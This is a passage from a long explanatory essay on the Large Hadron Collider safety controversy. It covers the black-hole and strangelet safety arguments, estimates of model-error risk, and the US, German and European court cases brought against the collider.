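| Space-time dimensions | Shortest time for serious damage to the Earth | Longest time for the destruction of a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hundreds of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
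| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | 10 million years (neutron star) |

Astronomers have found white dwarfs far older than the limits in the table. Giddings and Mangano listed eight with suitable masses and magnetic fields weak enough to let the cosmic rays through. One, WD1236-495, has 1.1 times the Sun's mass and is at least about a billion years old. Even if every cosmic ray were an iron nucleus, which would produce far fewer black holes than protons would, a white dwarf should trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. If black holes could destroy the Earth quickly, they should already have destroyed these stars.

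The evidence from neutron stars is weaker. Their magnetic fields drain energy from incoming cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano considered neutron stars with an orbiting companion. Cosmic rays would hit the companion and make neutral black holes, some of which would fly into the neutron star. The argument works only if enough of the cosmic rays are protons or other light nuclei, which measurements suggested but had not confirmed. This weakness matters less because the neutron stars are needed mainly for cases in which a black hole would take about 100 billion years to destroy the Earth.

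The limits also depend on collision energy, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider.

For strangelets, the reviewers had data from RHIC that the Brookhaven committee did not have. In *Bewertung der Sicherheit von Teilchenkollisionen am LHC*, the German translation of their report, Ellis and colleagues explain that the particles from RHIC's collisions matched a simple model of a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot and have a lower density of the protons and neutrons needed to build a strangelet, so they should make fewer strangelets than RHIC's. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, and the results fitted the same model. This made iron a more reasonable substitute for gold in the Moon argument. Ellis and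 colleagues conceded that nobody had rigorously proved that a stable strangelet must have a positive charge.

### Plaga, Rössler and the physicists' replies

In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), Rainer Plaga, a physicist in Bonn, described a danger that the survival of white dwarfs might not rule out. He used a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes emit Hawking radiation, but much more weakly than usual. In his example, a black hole inside the Earth would grow to about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. Its radiation would push back the incoming matter and stop its growth, but the black hole would keep turning matter into radiation at 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to a 12-megaton explosion every second. The same object inside a white dwarf would produce far less heat than the star normally loses, so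 the star would survive and astronomers would notice nothing.

Plaga also pointed out a gap in the original argument. Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes with at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because nobody could reliably predict how lighter ones would behave. Plaga suggested that lighter ones might pass through a white dwarf.

He proposed that CERN raise the energy in steps of about a factor of two, analyze more than a tiny fraction of the collisions whenever the machine ran, and stop at once if the detectors saw signs of a long-lived black hole. He cited the Asilomar statement on recombinant DNA as a precedent. CERN did start high-energy collisions at half the design energy in 2010, but it did so because of technical problems with the machine.

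In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano replied that a black hole of the size in Plaga's example would emit about a tenth of a microwatt, 10²³ times less than he had calculated. They said he had used the ordinary relation between a black hole's mass and its size where extra dimensions made it invalid. Plaga had assumed that the radiation was weaker than usual, yet his calculation made it enormously stronger. He answered that he had deliberately used the formula from the Casadio and Harms model, but this does not explain why a black hole of that size should be so bright. Giddings and Mangano did not answer his point about lighter black holes.

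Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009), in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*, argued that black holes would not grow catastrophically. Plaga replied that they had considered only values below 10,000 kilograms for a quantity called the critical mass. He said that growth would become catastrophic above about 13,000 kilograms, and that experiments still allowed values of more than 100,000. He had shown that their conclusion depended on which values they considered, but he had no evidence that the true value was in the dangerous range.

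Otto Rössler, a biochemist at the University of Tübingen known for his work on chaos theory, made his case mostly in public. He reinterpreted Einstein's equations so that the surface of a black hole lay infinitely far from any outside observer, and concluded that black holes neither evaporate nor carry a charge, and that one could consume the Earth within months or years. If he had been right, black holes would have been both stable and neutral, a combination that Giddings and Mangano considered very unlikely, and he would still have had to explain why white dwarfs survive. In 2008, two specialists in relativity, Hermann Nicolai and Domenico Giulini, found that he had misunderstood the theory and had not logically connected his argument to the LHC.

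### Who wrote and checked the reviews

According to Lübbert's *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (2008), a paper for the German parliament's research service, Swiss and French environmental assessments covered only conventional problems such as waste, noise and construction traffic. CERN therefore set up its own panels. The 2003 panel had six particle physicists, five of them from institutions outside CERN. Lübbert thought CERN had probably ordered a second report because the first was too technical for most readers and because critics had pointed out that cosmic-ray products and collider products move at different speeds.

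The 2008 report was scientifically stronger, but its authors were less independent. All five gave CERN's theory division as their address, although Igor Tkachev's permanent post was in Moscow. One of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, also co-wrote the black-hole paper on which the report depended. His co-author on that paper, Steven Giddings, worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, but also listed CERN as an affiliation.

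In May 2008, CERN told Lübbert that the report was late because outside experts were testing every statement in it. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises its governing council, then endorsed the report after five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, reviewed it. Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker (2008), none of whom listed a CERN affiliation, also ruled out a disaster in *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC*. Critics still wanted a neutral body to repeat the review. Lübbert thought this was only partly possible because the field is so specialized.

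John Ellis, who co-wrote the 2008 safety review, told Physics World in 2010 that there had been no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and called them a "foregone conclusion". Johnson, the law professor, reports this remark in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) and complains that physicists kept adopting new safety arguments as developments in theory undermined the old ones. Revising an argument is normal in science, and Giddings and Mangano added the evidence from stars without giving up the case for evaporation. Ellis may have meant only that evidence from cosmic rays had already settled the matter, but his remark makes it harder to present the reviews as an open search for danger.

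### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but gave no probability. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that such a conclusion holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote the total risk as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

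where X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound. The second half of the formula is the contribution of model error.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is wrong, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's published estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the estimate further would hardly change the total.

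To judge how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may make fewer serious errors, but many errors never lead to a retraction. A mistake can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, for example, the designers understood the basic theory but left an important reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

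The supernova argument for collider safety takes about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far above the published risk of one in 500 million per year. After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom also found a real gap in the safety reasoning. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, even in a universe where most planets are destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year. The white-dwarf argument largely avoids this problem, because people would still be here to notice if distant white dwarfs were missing.

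Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the total risk of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people alive would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance that the safety argument is wrong is one in 10,000, the risk of disaster in that case must be below 0.15 percent. They saw no reason to assume it was that low without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the 2008 report.

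The main objection is that nobody knows the risk of disaster if the argument is wrong, as Ord and colleagues admitted. The table keeps the chance of a mistake at one in 10,000 and varies only that risk.

| Risk of disaster if the argument is wrong | Contribution to total risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 650 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.65 |
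| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.00065 |

The expected loss changes by a factor of ten million, and no experiment supports one row over another. The philosopher Huw Price gives a general reply to this kind of objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that people managing risks often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to make an estimate, but it does not justify any particular one. Ord and colleagues put the burden of proof on the collider's supporters by asking them to show that the number is below 0.15 percent.

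An arithmetic error in the white-dwarf calculation would not affect the argument that black holes evaporate. An error in quantum theory might undermine that argument, but the white dwarfs would still be evidence of safety. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments in this way. If two independent arguments each had a one-in-100 chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be one in 10,000. The real arguments are not fully independent, since they share some physics and the same two physicists put them together.

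To make such mistakes less likely, Ord and colleagues recommended that other researchers repeat the calculations independently. They also wanted two opposing teams of reviewers, as Francesco Calogero had suggested for Brookhaven.

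## The collider lawsuit in the United States

Walter Wagner had failed to stop RHIC in court, and in 2008 he tried to stop the LHC. On March 21 he and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer living in Hawaii, sued the Department of Energy, its laboratory Fermilab, the National Science Foundation and CERN in federal court in Honolulu. Representing themselves, they asked for an injunction to keep the collider from running until the US government had met its duties under NEPA.

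Wagner and Sancho said the collider might destroy the Earth by creating a strangelet, a black hole or a magnetic monopole. A monopole is a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, and they thought it might start a runaway reaction. They acknowledged that scientists had competing theories about what the collisions would do.

The government asked the judge to dismiss the case. Its main witness, an Energy Department physics manager named Bruce Strauss, attached CERN's new safety review to his statement and called the experiments completely safe. The government's lawyers also argued that:

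- the plaintiffs lacked standing because the harm was conjectural;
- no order from the court could give them effective relief;
- they had sued too late;
- European policy documents did not bind the United States;
- American help with the collider was too small to trigger NEPA.

The argument that the lawsuit came too late was harsh, because it left only two years to sue after physicists calculated that the collider might make black holes. The law allows six years to sue the government. If that period began when the US agreed to help build the collider, in December 1997, it ended in 2003.

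CERN did not take part. Wagner and Sancho asked for a default judgment against it, but a Swiss diplomat wrote to the court that CERN disputed the court's jurisdiction because of how the plaintiffs had delivered the complaint.

### Nine percent of the cost

Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on September 26, 2008, in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008). She had already rejected the claims based on European policy documents, including the precautionary principle, because the US had never made those documents part of its law. That left the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which applies only to a "major Federal action". To decide whether an agency's role in another party's project meets that test, judges look at its share of the funding and its control over the work.

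The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9.1 percent, most of it from the Energy Department. It had also helped build 38 of the roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of the four detectors. No fixed percentage makes a project federal, but Gillmor cited earlier cases in which shares of 10, 6 and 1.6 percent had been too little.

Gillmor's calculation covered only construction, although the feared accident could happen only while the machine was running. The National Science Foundation planned to spend another $87 million on running and maintaining the detectors, and the Energy Department had budgeted $63 million for 2008 and $72 million for 2009. Gillmor left these sums out because budgeting money does not irreversibly commit it. This puts a plaintiff in a difficult position, because money an agency has not yet spent does not count,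 and NEPA no longer requires an impact statement once the agency has carried out its part.

The United States' lack of control over the collider was a better reason to dismiss the case. The country could attend meetings of CERN's council but had no vote, and it had no say in how CERN ran the collider. The plaintiffs disputed this at the hearing but offered no substantive written evidence.

Gillmor did not rule on standing or on whether the collider was safe, although she accepted a brief from Sheldon Glashow, Frank Wilczek and Richard Wilson, three physicists who had commented on the RHIC scare. She wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists" and belonged in the political process. That process offered Wagner and Sancho a limited remedy, because Congress could have withheld American money but had no more authority over CERN than the judge did.

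Sancho nevertheless called the suit an "unbelievable success" that had pushed CERN to do a safety study, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, called this "absolute nonsense" and said that both of CERN's reviews predated the suit. CERN published the second review after Wagner and Sancho sued, but Gillies was probably right that work on it had begun earlier.

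Opponents of the collider may still have been able to sue in another American court. Cuniberti (2008) noted in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* that Gillmor had ruled only on a federal court's power to hear this claim, so a state court might have been able to hear a different one. Johnson suggested suing in Illinois, where Fermilab was going to process LHC data for CERN. He argued that CERN's treaties gave it immunity in Switzerland and France but not in the United States.

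### The appeal

Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The collider was already running when three judges upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* on August 24, 2010. They ruled that he lacked standing, a question Gillmor had not decided.

The judges found that Wagner failed all three parts of the test. He had not shown an injury, because the law requires a "credible threat of harm" and he had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". He had not shown that the US government would cause the harm, since CERN had proposed and built the collider and the government had no control over it. He had also not shown that the court could help him, because CERN was not a party to the case and an order against the American agencies would not have affected the collider.

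The second and third reasons would have defeated the suit even if the danger had been real. The first reason would matter more in another case, but the judges dealt with it in a few sentences. They did not discuss the safety reviews or say how large a risk would have been credible. The decision is unpublished and not a precedent, so a later court can consider the question afresh.

### When a small risk was enough

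Four years earlier, another appeals court had heard a case about a risk of less than one in 100,000. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed farmers to keep using some methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, despite a general ban under an international treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. Its expert predicted that the exemption would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

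The judges first dismissed the suit because they thought the annual risk to the group's members was trivial. They changed their minds after EPA's own expert explained that lifetime risk was the better measure. In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), they put a person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule at one in 200,000 by the pesticide industry's estimate, or one in 129,000 by EPA's. The group had nearly half a million members:

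500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5

500,000 ÷ 129,000 ≈ 3.9

The judges inferred that two to four of the group's members would get cancer and held that this was enough for standing. The group then lost on the merits because the treaty decisions it relied on were not enforceable in US courts.

A collider could pose the same risk to each person as a pesticide and still look very different to a judge. In the pesticide case, about four members would be expected to get cancer, and if the cancers occur independently, the chance that at least one member gets ill is more than 90 percent. Suppose a collider has a one-in-129,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths among the members is also about four, but the chance that anyone dies is only one in 129,000. A judge who asks whether some member will probably be hurt would hear the pesticide case and dismiss the collider case. A judge who treats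 the added risk itself as an injury would have no reason to distinguish them.

The D.C. Circuit did not choose between these approaches. It warned that counting every speculative risk would let plaintiffs describe any imagined harm as an increased risk, making the requirement of an imminent injury meaningless. The pesticide case avoided that problem because both sides used the same model, built by EPA's expert. Wagner and Sancho had no estimate that the government accepted.

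In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court made it harder to establish standing based on statistics. It refused to let an environmental group rely on the likelihood that some of its many members would be affected, and required the group to identify one who would be. Mank (2011), who had earlier argued that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test, considered what the decision meant for the pesticide ruling. A collider plaintiff can easily identify a victim, since a disaster would kill everyone, but must still show that the threat is realistic.

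Johnson found an older case that seems to help plaintiffs more. In 1946 a railroad in Kentucky tried to stop a coal company from removing the pillars of coal that held up its mine, because the mountainside might slide onto the tracks. The trial judge refused, reasoning that a landslide would hit a train only by an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed that decision, saying that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

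Taken literally, that rule would ban railroads too. The facts in that case were also stronger than those in Wagner's. The trial judge had found that the mining would probably make the ground slip, and the main doubt was whether a train would be passing at the time. With the LHC, it was unclear whether the dangerous process existed in nature at all.

### The 1986 rule on improbable catastrophes

A plaintiff who gets into court under NEPA must still show that the agency had to study such a remote disaster. From 1978, an agency that went ahead despite important gaps in its knowledge had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, dropped this requirement in 1986, explaining in the Federal Register that it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

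The council had earlier considered requiring a minimum probability before an agency had to examine a harm. It withdrew that idea after some critics objected that it would weaken the study of unlikely but severe events. The 1986 rule instead depended on the quality of the evidence. An agency had to obtain missing information about a serious harm if the information was essential to its choice and the cost was not exorbitant. Otherwise it had to:

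1. disclose that the information was missing;
2. explain why it mattered;
3. summarize the credible scientific evidence;
4. evaluate the harm using theories or methods generally accepted by scientists.

The duty covered low-probability catastrophes, provided that the analysis was supported by "credible scientific evidence", was not based on "pure conjecture" and stayed within the bounds of reason. There had to be a scientific account of how a disaster could happen, but an objector did not have to show that it was likely.

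If NEPA had applied to the LHC, the black-hole claim would have met part of this standard. Physicists had published calculations of black-hole production but had no consistent theory of stable, neutral black holes. An agency could probably have satisfied the rule by describing the calculations and explaining why the survival of white dwarfs made a disaster implausible.

The rule required accepted methods, which is less demanding than requiring accepted conclusions. Under it, Rainer Plaga had a better claim to a reply than Otto Rössler, because Plaga started from a published model of black holes while Rössler reinterpreted Einstein's equations. But the field whose judgment was in dispute would still have decided which methods were acceptable.

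The Ninth Circuit applied these ideas in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). The commission had licensed a storage site for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California without considering the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. It argued that an attack was too unlikely to consider, that nobody could calculate its probability, that the residents were really asking for a worst-case analysis, and that a public review could not handle secret security information.

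The court rejected all four arguments. It noted that the commission was conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against the same threat that the commission called too speculative to study. The court said an agency could examine how attackers might strike, and what a release of radiation would do, without knowing the odds of an attack. It found that the residents were asking for the range of likely effects if an attack happened, not the worst effect imaginable. It also held that secrecy might justify changing the procedure but did not excuse the commission from doing the study.

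Wagner would have had difficulty using this decision. The commission could refuse the license, and its conduct showed that it took the threat seriously, while the Energy Department had no power over CERN and had consistently denied any danger. The same appeals court had also ruled in 1988 that the Air Force did not have to study nuclear war before building an emergency radio network, because the connection between the two was too weak.

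Other judges were less receptive. In 2009 the appeals court for New Jersey and neighboring states held that a terrorist attack was too remote to count as an effect of relicensing a nuclear plant. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) called that conclusion troubling. The California residents gained little from their victory. The commission wrote a supplemental assessment, and the Ninth Circuit rejected their challenge to it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011).

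### Would the suit fare differently now?

A suit like Wagner and Sancho's would probably fail more quickly today. In 2023 Congress amended NEPA to exclude projects that have little federal funding, or that have little federal involvement and an outcome the agency cannot control. The amendment is close to Gillmor's reasoning, and it gives judges a statutory basis for dismissing a case about a foreign collider.

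The Supreme Court then narrowed judicial review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided 8–0 on May 29, 2025. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah, and a lower court had faulted the board for not studying enough of the railway's consequences. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the justices held that the lower court should have deferred more to the board, and that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects at either end of the line.

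Judges must now accept an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a review if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness", a phrase that Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* (2025) quotes from the ruling. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* (2025) adds that an agency need not study effects it has no authority to prevent. That rule would have defeated Wagner and Sancho's lawsuit. The article also notes that a court that finds a review inadequate does not always have to suspend the project while the agency fixes it. This makes injunctions like those issued against NIH and the Army in 1985 harder to obtain.

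The Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew its NEPA regulations in 2025, after an order from President Trump, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The statute still requires agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but the withdrawal removed the government-wide rule that these can include very unlikely catastrophes. Each agency can address the matter in its own procedures, and judges will have to decide what the statute requires.

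These changes would matter most for a machine that a federal agency builds and controls, as the Energy Department did with RHIC. A plaintiff could then show who was responsible and what a court could order. But if the agency had published a reasoned safety report, even one by physicists who wanted the experiment to go ahead, a judge would now have difficulty rejecting the report. An agency that wrote only a sentence or a paragraph about the danger, as NIH and the Army had done, would still be vulnerable in court.

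### Johnson's test for the assessors

Johnson published *The Black Hole Case* while Wagner's appeal was pending. He wanted judges to estimate how likely the safety assessors were to be wrong, and he divided the inquiry into four parts.

One question is whether the underlying theory is too new to rely on. Physicists had changed their safety argument about black holes twice in nine years, and Johnson thought a judge should be wary of assurances that changed so quickly.

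A judge would also look for ordinary mistakes in data, calculations and assumptions. For example, CERN's argument about white dwarfs used eight stars, and the data for five of them came from a single 2007 paper. The researchers who made those measurements could hardly have known that anyone would use them to judge the safety of a machine.

The other two parts concern the people involved. Well-meaning experts can fall into groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a close-knit group values agreement over realistically weighing the alternatives. Johnson saw the usual conditions for groupthink at CERN, where physicists knew one another well, the leadership wanted to run the machine, and outsiders' opinions counted for little. He described a talk at which John Ellis, who co-wrote the safety review, asked anyone who thought the black holes would be stable to raise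 a hand, and then joked that he was holding a laser. Johnson took the joke as a warning to dissenters, which reads a lot into it.

Finally, experts may act from self-interest. Johnson pointed out that a drug company would cause a scandal if it relied on its own employees to certify a medicine as safe. A physicist with private doubts also had little to gain by speaking up, because he or she would look foolish if the collider proved harmless, and nobody would survive to give credit for the warning if it did not.

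Unlike outside critics, judges can make an organization hand over its internal documents and have witnesses questioned under oath. Johnson cited the investigation of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam damaged its heat shield. The investigators blamed NASA's organizational culture as much as the foam. The example supports his view that outsiders can recognize poor judgment in a technical organization. But the investigators already knew which assurance had been wrong, while a judge in 2008 would not have known whether any of the assurances about the LHC were wrong.

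The most serious difficulty with Johnson's test is that nearly every large experiment would do badly on it. The specialists know one another, they have spent years and billions on the project, and few outsiders can check their work. If safe and dangerous machines do equally badly, a judge cannot use the result to decide which one to stop. In the formula that Ord and colleagues used, the test helps to estimate the chance that the safety argument is wrong, but it gives almost no information about the risk of disaster if the argument is wrong. A judge who read the emails, heard the witnesses and put the chance of error at one in 10 would still need a physicist to estimate that risk, which is what Johnson was trying to avoid.

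Johnson counted every revision of the black-hole arguments against the assessors, a rule that would discourage them from correcting their work. He also applied his test almost entirely to the laboratory, although Wagner had sued over RHIC twice and specialists had found basic mistakes in Rössler's physics. A judge who examined the objectors as closely as the laboratory might have trusted both less.

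Johnson thought a judge could base an injunction on any one of the four parts, though he took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC and considered the odds of disaster slim. A finding of bias or groupthink seems a weak reason to ban an experiment. It is a much better reason for a short delay while independent reviewers check the safety case, because their review would correct the fault the judge had found.

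## The collider complaints in Germany and before other European courts

The American judges dismissed Wagner's suit without saying how likely a disaster would have to be before a court took it seriously. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court discussed that question at some length in 2010, when it ruled against a German woman living in Zurich who had asked it to make her government act against the LHC. The court relied on principles it had developed in the 1970s for nuclear power.

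### Kalkar and residual risk

In December 1972, licensing authorities issued the first construction permit for a reactor at Kalkar, in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. It was a fast breeder, designed to make more plutonium fuel than it consumes. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the license revoked. On appeal, the state's higher administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete rules for such a dangerous technology, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht).

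In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Bundesverfassungsgericht upheld the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed a license only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The court compared this standard with two weaker ones. A law can refer to generally recognized technical rules, which only require officials to find out what most practitioners think, but these rules lag behind new developments. It can also refer to the "state of the art", which keeps up better but is harder for officials and courts to establish. The act went further than either because the required precautions would change whenever the science did.

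Even this strict standard did not demand certainty. Officials could license a reactor although nobody could completely rule out future damage, and the remaining uncertainty was the residual risk. The judges required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the lower it had to be. They left the executive to decide which risks were acceptable. Parliament would have to reconsider its policy if new developments called it into question.

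The judges gave no figure for an acceptable residual risk, unlike the British nuclear waste guidelines that Kent used to assess RHIC. In practice the limit was partly political. Kersten (2012) describes how the German government decided in 2010 to delay closing the country's reactors, then restarted the phaseout after the Fukushima accident and set the end of 2022 as the deadline for the last shutdown. The accident changed how much risk German politicians would accept, even though the German reactors were the same as before.

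### CERN's immunity and the application to Strasbourg

European opponents of the LHC had difficulty suing CERN because it has legal immunity. An agreement of 1955 gave the organization its immunities in Switzerland, according to Bundesblatt (2024), the Swiss government's official gazette. A protocol signed in 2004 extended similar protection to CERN in its other member states. Under Article 5 of the protocol, as published by CERN, nobody can take the organization to court over its official activities, except in a few matters such as traffic accidents and the enforcement of arbitration awards. The CERN Council can waive the immunity in a particular case, but it consists of delegates from the states that fund the collider.

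The opponents therefore turned to the member states. In late August 2008, three people from Switzerland, Germany and Austria applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears human rights complaints against European states. They argued that the collider endangered the right to life, and asked the court to have the launch suspended while it considered their complaint. *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*, a Science 2.0 blog post sympathetic to the critics, reported that the court refused three days later, on August 29, without giving reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* lists Otto Rössler among the opponents, but Science 2.0 reported that he was not involved in the application, although it drew heavily on his theories.

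The refusal did not decide the main complaint, and a spokeswoman for the court expected the proceedings to take several years. The three applicants had submitted Rainer Plaga's paper on slowly evaporating black holes, which appeared too late to be considered in CERN's 2008 safety review. By late 2009, no court, including the one in Strasbourg, had given an opinion on the merits of a suit against the LHC, and Johnson wrote then that none seemed likely to.

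*Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*, decided in November 2025, suggests another difficulty that such an application can face in Strasbourg. Three people complained that Austria had refused to ban the sale of fossil fuels. The European Court of Human Rights' *Inadmissibility decision concerning Austria* (2025) explains that they had not provided evidence that climate change had affected them personally, for instance through their health or through drought. The title of Pels's commentary, *Proving the Obvious*, raises the question of whether this demands too much evidence. A collider opponent would have the reverse problem, because the destruction of the Earth would affect everyone personally, but few scientists believe that the collider could cause it.

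### The German complaint

The woman in Zurich, whom the German courts did not name publicly, sued her own government. The German constitution protects life and physical integrity, and German courts interpret this to mean that the state must protect people from others as well as not harm them itself. She said that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left, and argued that Germany, as a member of CERN, had to press the organization to limit the collider to energies that older accelerators had used, at least until somebody refuted the warnings with evidence.

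This was a more modest demand than Wagner's, because the collider could have kept running. But it would have run at about 2 TeV instead of 14, too low for most of the new physics CERN had built it to look for.

The administrative court in Cologne refused her an interim order on September 8, 2008, two days before the planned start. The higher administrative court in Münster, which had referred the Kalkar case, turned her down in November and again in December. The judges held that harm to her was not sufficiently probable. In their view, the government had investigated and assessed the risk as required, and they saw no sign that it had ignored a relevant way an accident might happen.

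She then went to the Federal Constitutional Court. A chamber of judges declined to accept her complaint, but they did not object that her main case in the lower courts was still unfinished. CERN was restarting the collider after a breakdown and would probably reach the energy she feared before any final judgment. If she was right about the danger, winning later would not help her. On this point the judges took better account of irreversible harm than a court that makes plaintiffs wait until the danger is imminent.

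### How unlikely an apocalypse has to be

The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) started from the principle in *Kalkar* that the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Even a danger that exists only in theory can, in exceptional cases, violate the right to life. If a scientific project could have consequences of "apocalyptic" proportions, that outcome must be practically excluded according to the current state of science and technology.

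A sliding scale used alone could require the state to act on extremely small probabilities. Suppose the state had to act whenever the expected loss reached one death. The threshold probability would be one in 1,000 for an accident that killed 1,000 people, and about one in seven billion for an accident that killed everyone. If future generations also counted, the threshold would approach zero, and anyone who could imagine a way for an experiment to end the world could have it stopped.

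The judges avoided this by asking whether the complainant had raised a doubt that was reasonable given what science currently treats as established, or had described a merely hypothetical chain of events. The table shows what the state must do in each case.

| State of knowledge about the danger | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| Everyone agrees that the danger exists, as with radioactive material in a reactor | Make sure the danger is under control, with a lower tolerated probability for greater harm |
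| There is an intelligible route to catastrophe that scientists discuss or cannot completely exclude | Take suitable precautions, or stop if the state itself is taking part |
| Somebody points to a hypothetical chain of events beyond reasonable doubt | Nothing further, because this is residual risk |

"Beyond reasonable doubt" here describes a possibility that the evidence gives a reasonable person no grounds to suspect. The judges thought everyone in a technological society had to bear such uncertainties, because no experiment can rule out every surprise. They still required the government to exhaust the available sources of knowledge and have experts assess the risk before supporting the research.

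By 1999, physicists had published theories of how a collider might make a dangerous strangelet, and the Brookhaven committee conceded that no evidence from nature fully excluded it. A German court reviewing RHIC might therefore have had to ask for precautions under the demanding standard in the middle row. The laboratory could have replied that theory practically excluded a disaster, citing an estimated chance of 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The German judges did not say whether a theoretical estimate alone would be enough, or how low a probability must be to count as practical exclusion.

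### The duty to give a coherent account

The complaint failed because the woman had not given a coherent account of a danger that existed, which she had to do before the judges would ask whether Germany had done enough. She could not meet this requirement by challenging the government to prove the warning wrong. The judges reasoned that if officials had to refute every warning raised in public, they could no longer tell relevant warnings from irrelevant prophecies.

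The judges said that general distrust of the laws of physics is not enough. A complainant must address the evidence and arguments that others have offered against the claim. In an advanced field such as physics, the argument must also reach an adequate technical level, and any extra assumptions must not contradict well-tested knowledge.

The woman had relied partly on a theorem that the judges thought irrelevant to the collider's safety. She had added other ideas, including an "atto-quasar" and superfluidity, the ability of some very cold or dense fluids to flow without friction. By her own account, nobody had yet published these ideas scientifically or worked them out even in outline. Rössler used superfluidity to explain why neutron stars survive, telling Science 2.0 that black holes could pass through them without friction. Even if he was right, this would not explain why white dwarfs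 survive.

The judges also rejected explanations that were invented for a particular experiment and that nobody could check independently. The woman's argument was partly circular, because she cited the disasters she predicted as proof that the collider was dangerous. If a court accepted such an argument, anyone could stop any research project by writing a suitable warning about it.

The size of the feared disaster did not relax these requirements, because the judges held that it could oblige the state to act only after somebody had substantiated the warning. They considered this the main difference from nuclear power. In *Kalkar*, nobody disputed that a reactor contained deadly radioactive material, so the question was whether engineers could control it. In the LHC case, the government denied that any such hazard existed.

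The judges' distinction between reactors and the LHC is sound, but it depends on how one describes the danger. Everyone agreed that the LHC would produce collisions at energies no laboratory had reached, and some physicists hoped that these would create black holes. The disagreement was over whether such black holes could grow. Much of the argument over reactors was similarly about whether a known hazard could escape its barriers. The distinction holds because people had measured what radioactivity does to the body, while nobody had observed a microscopic black hole.

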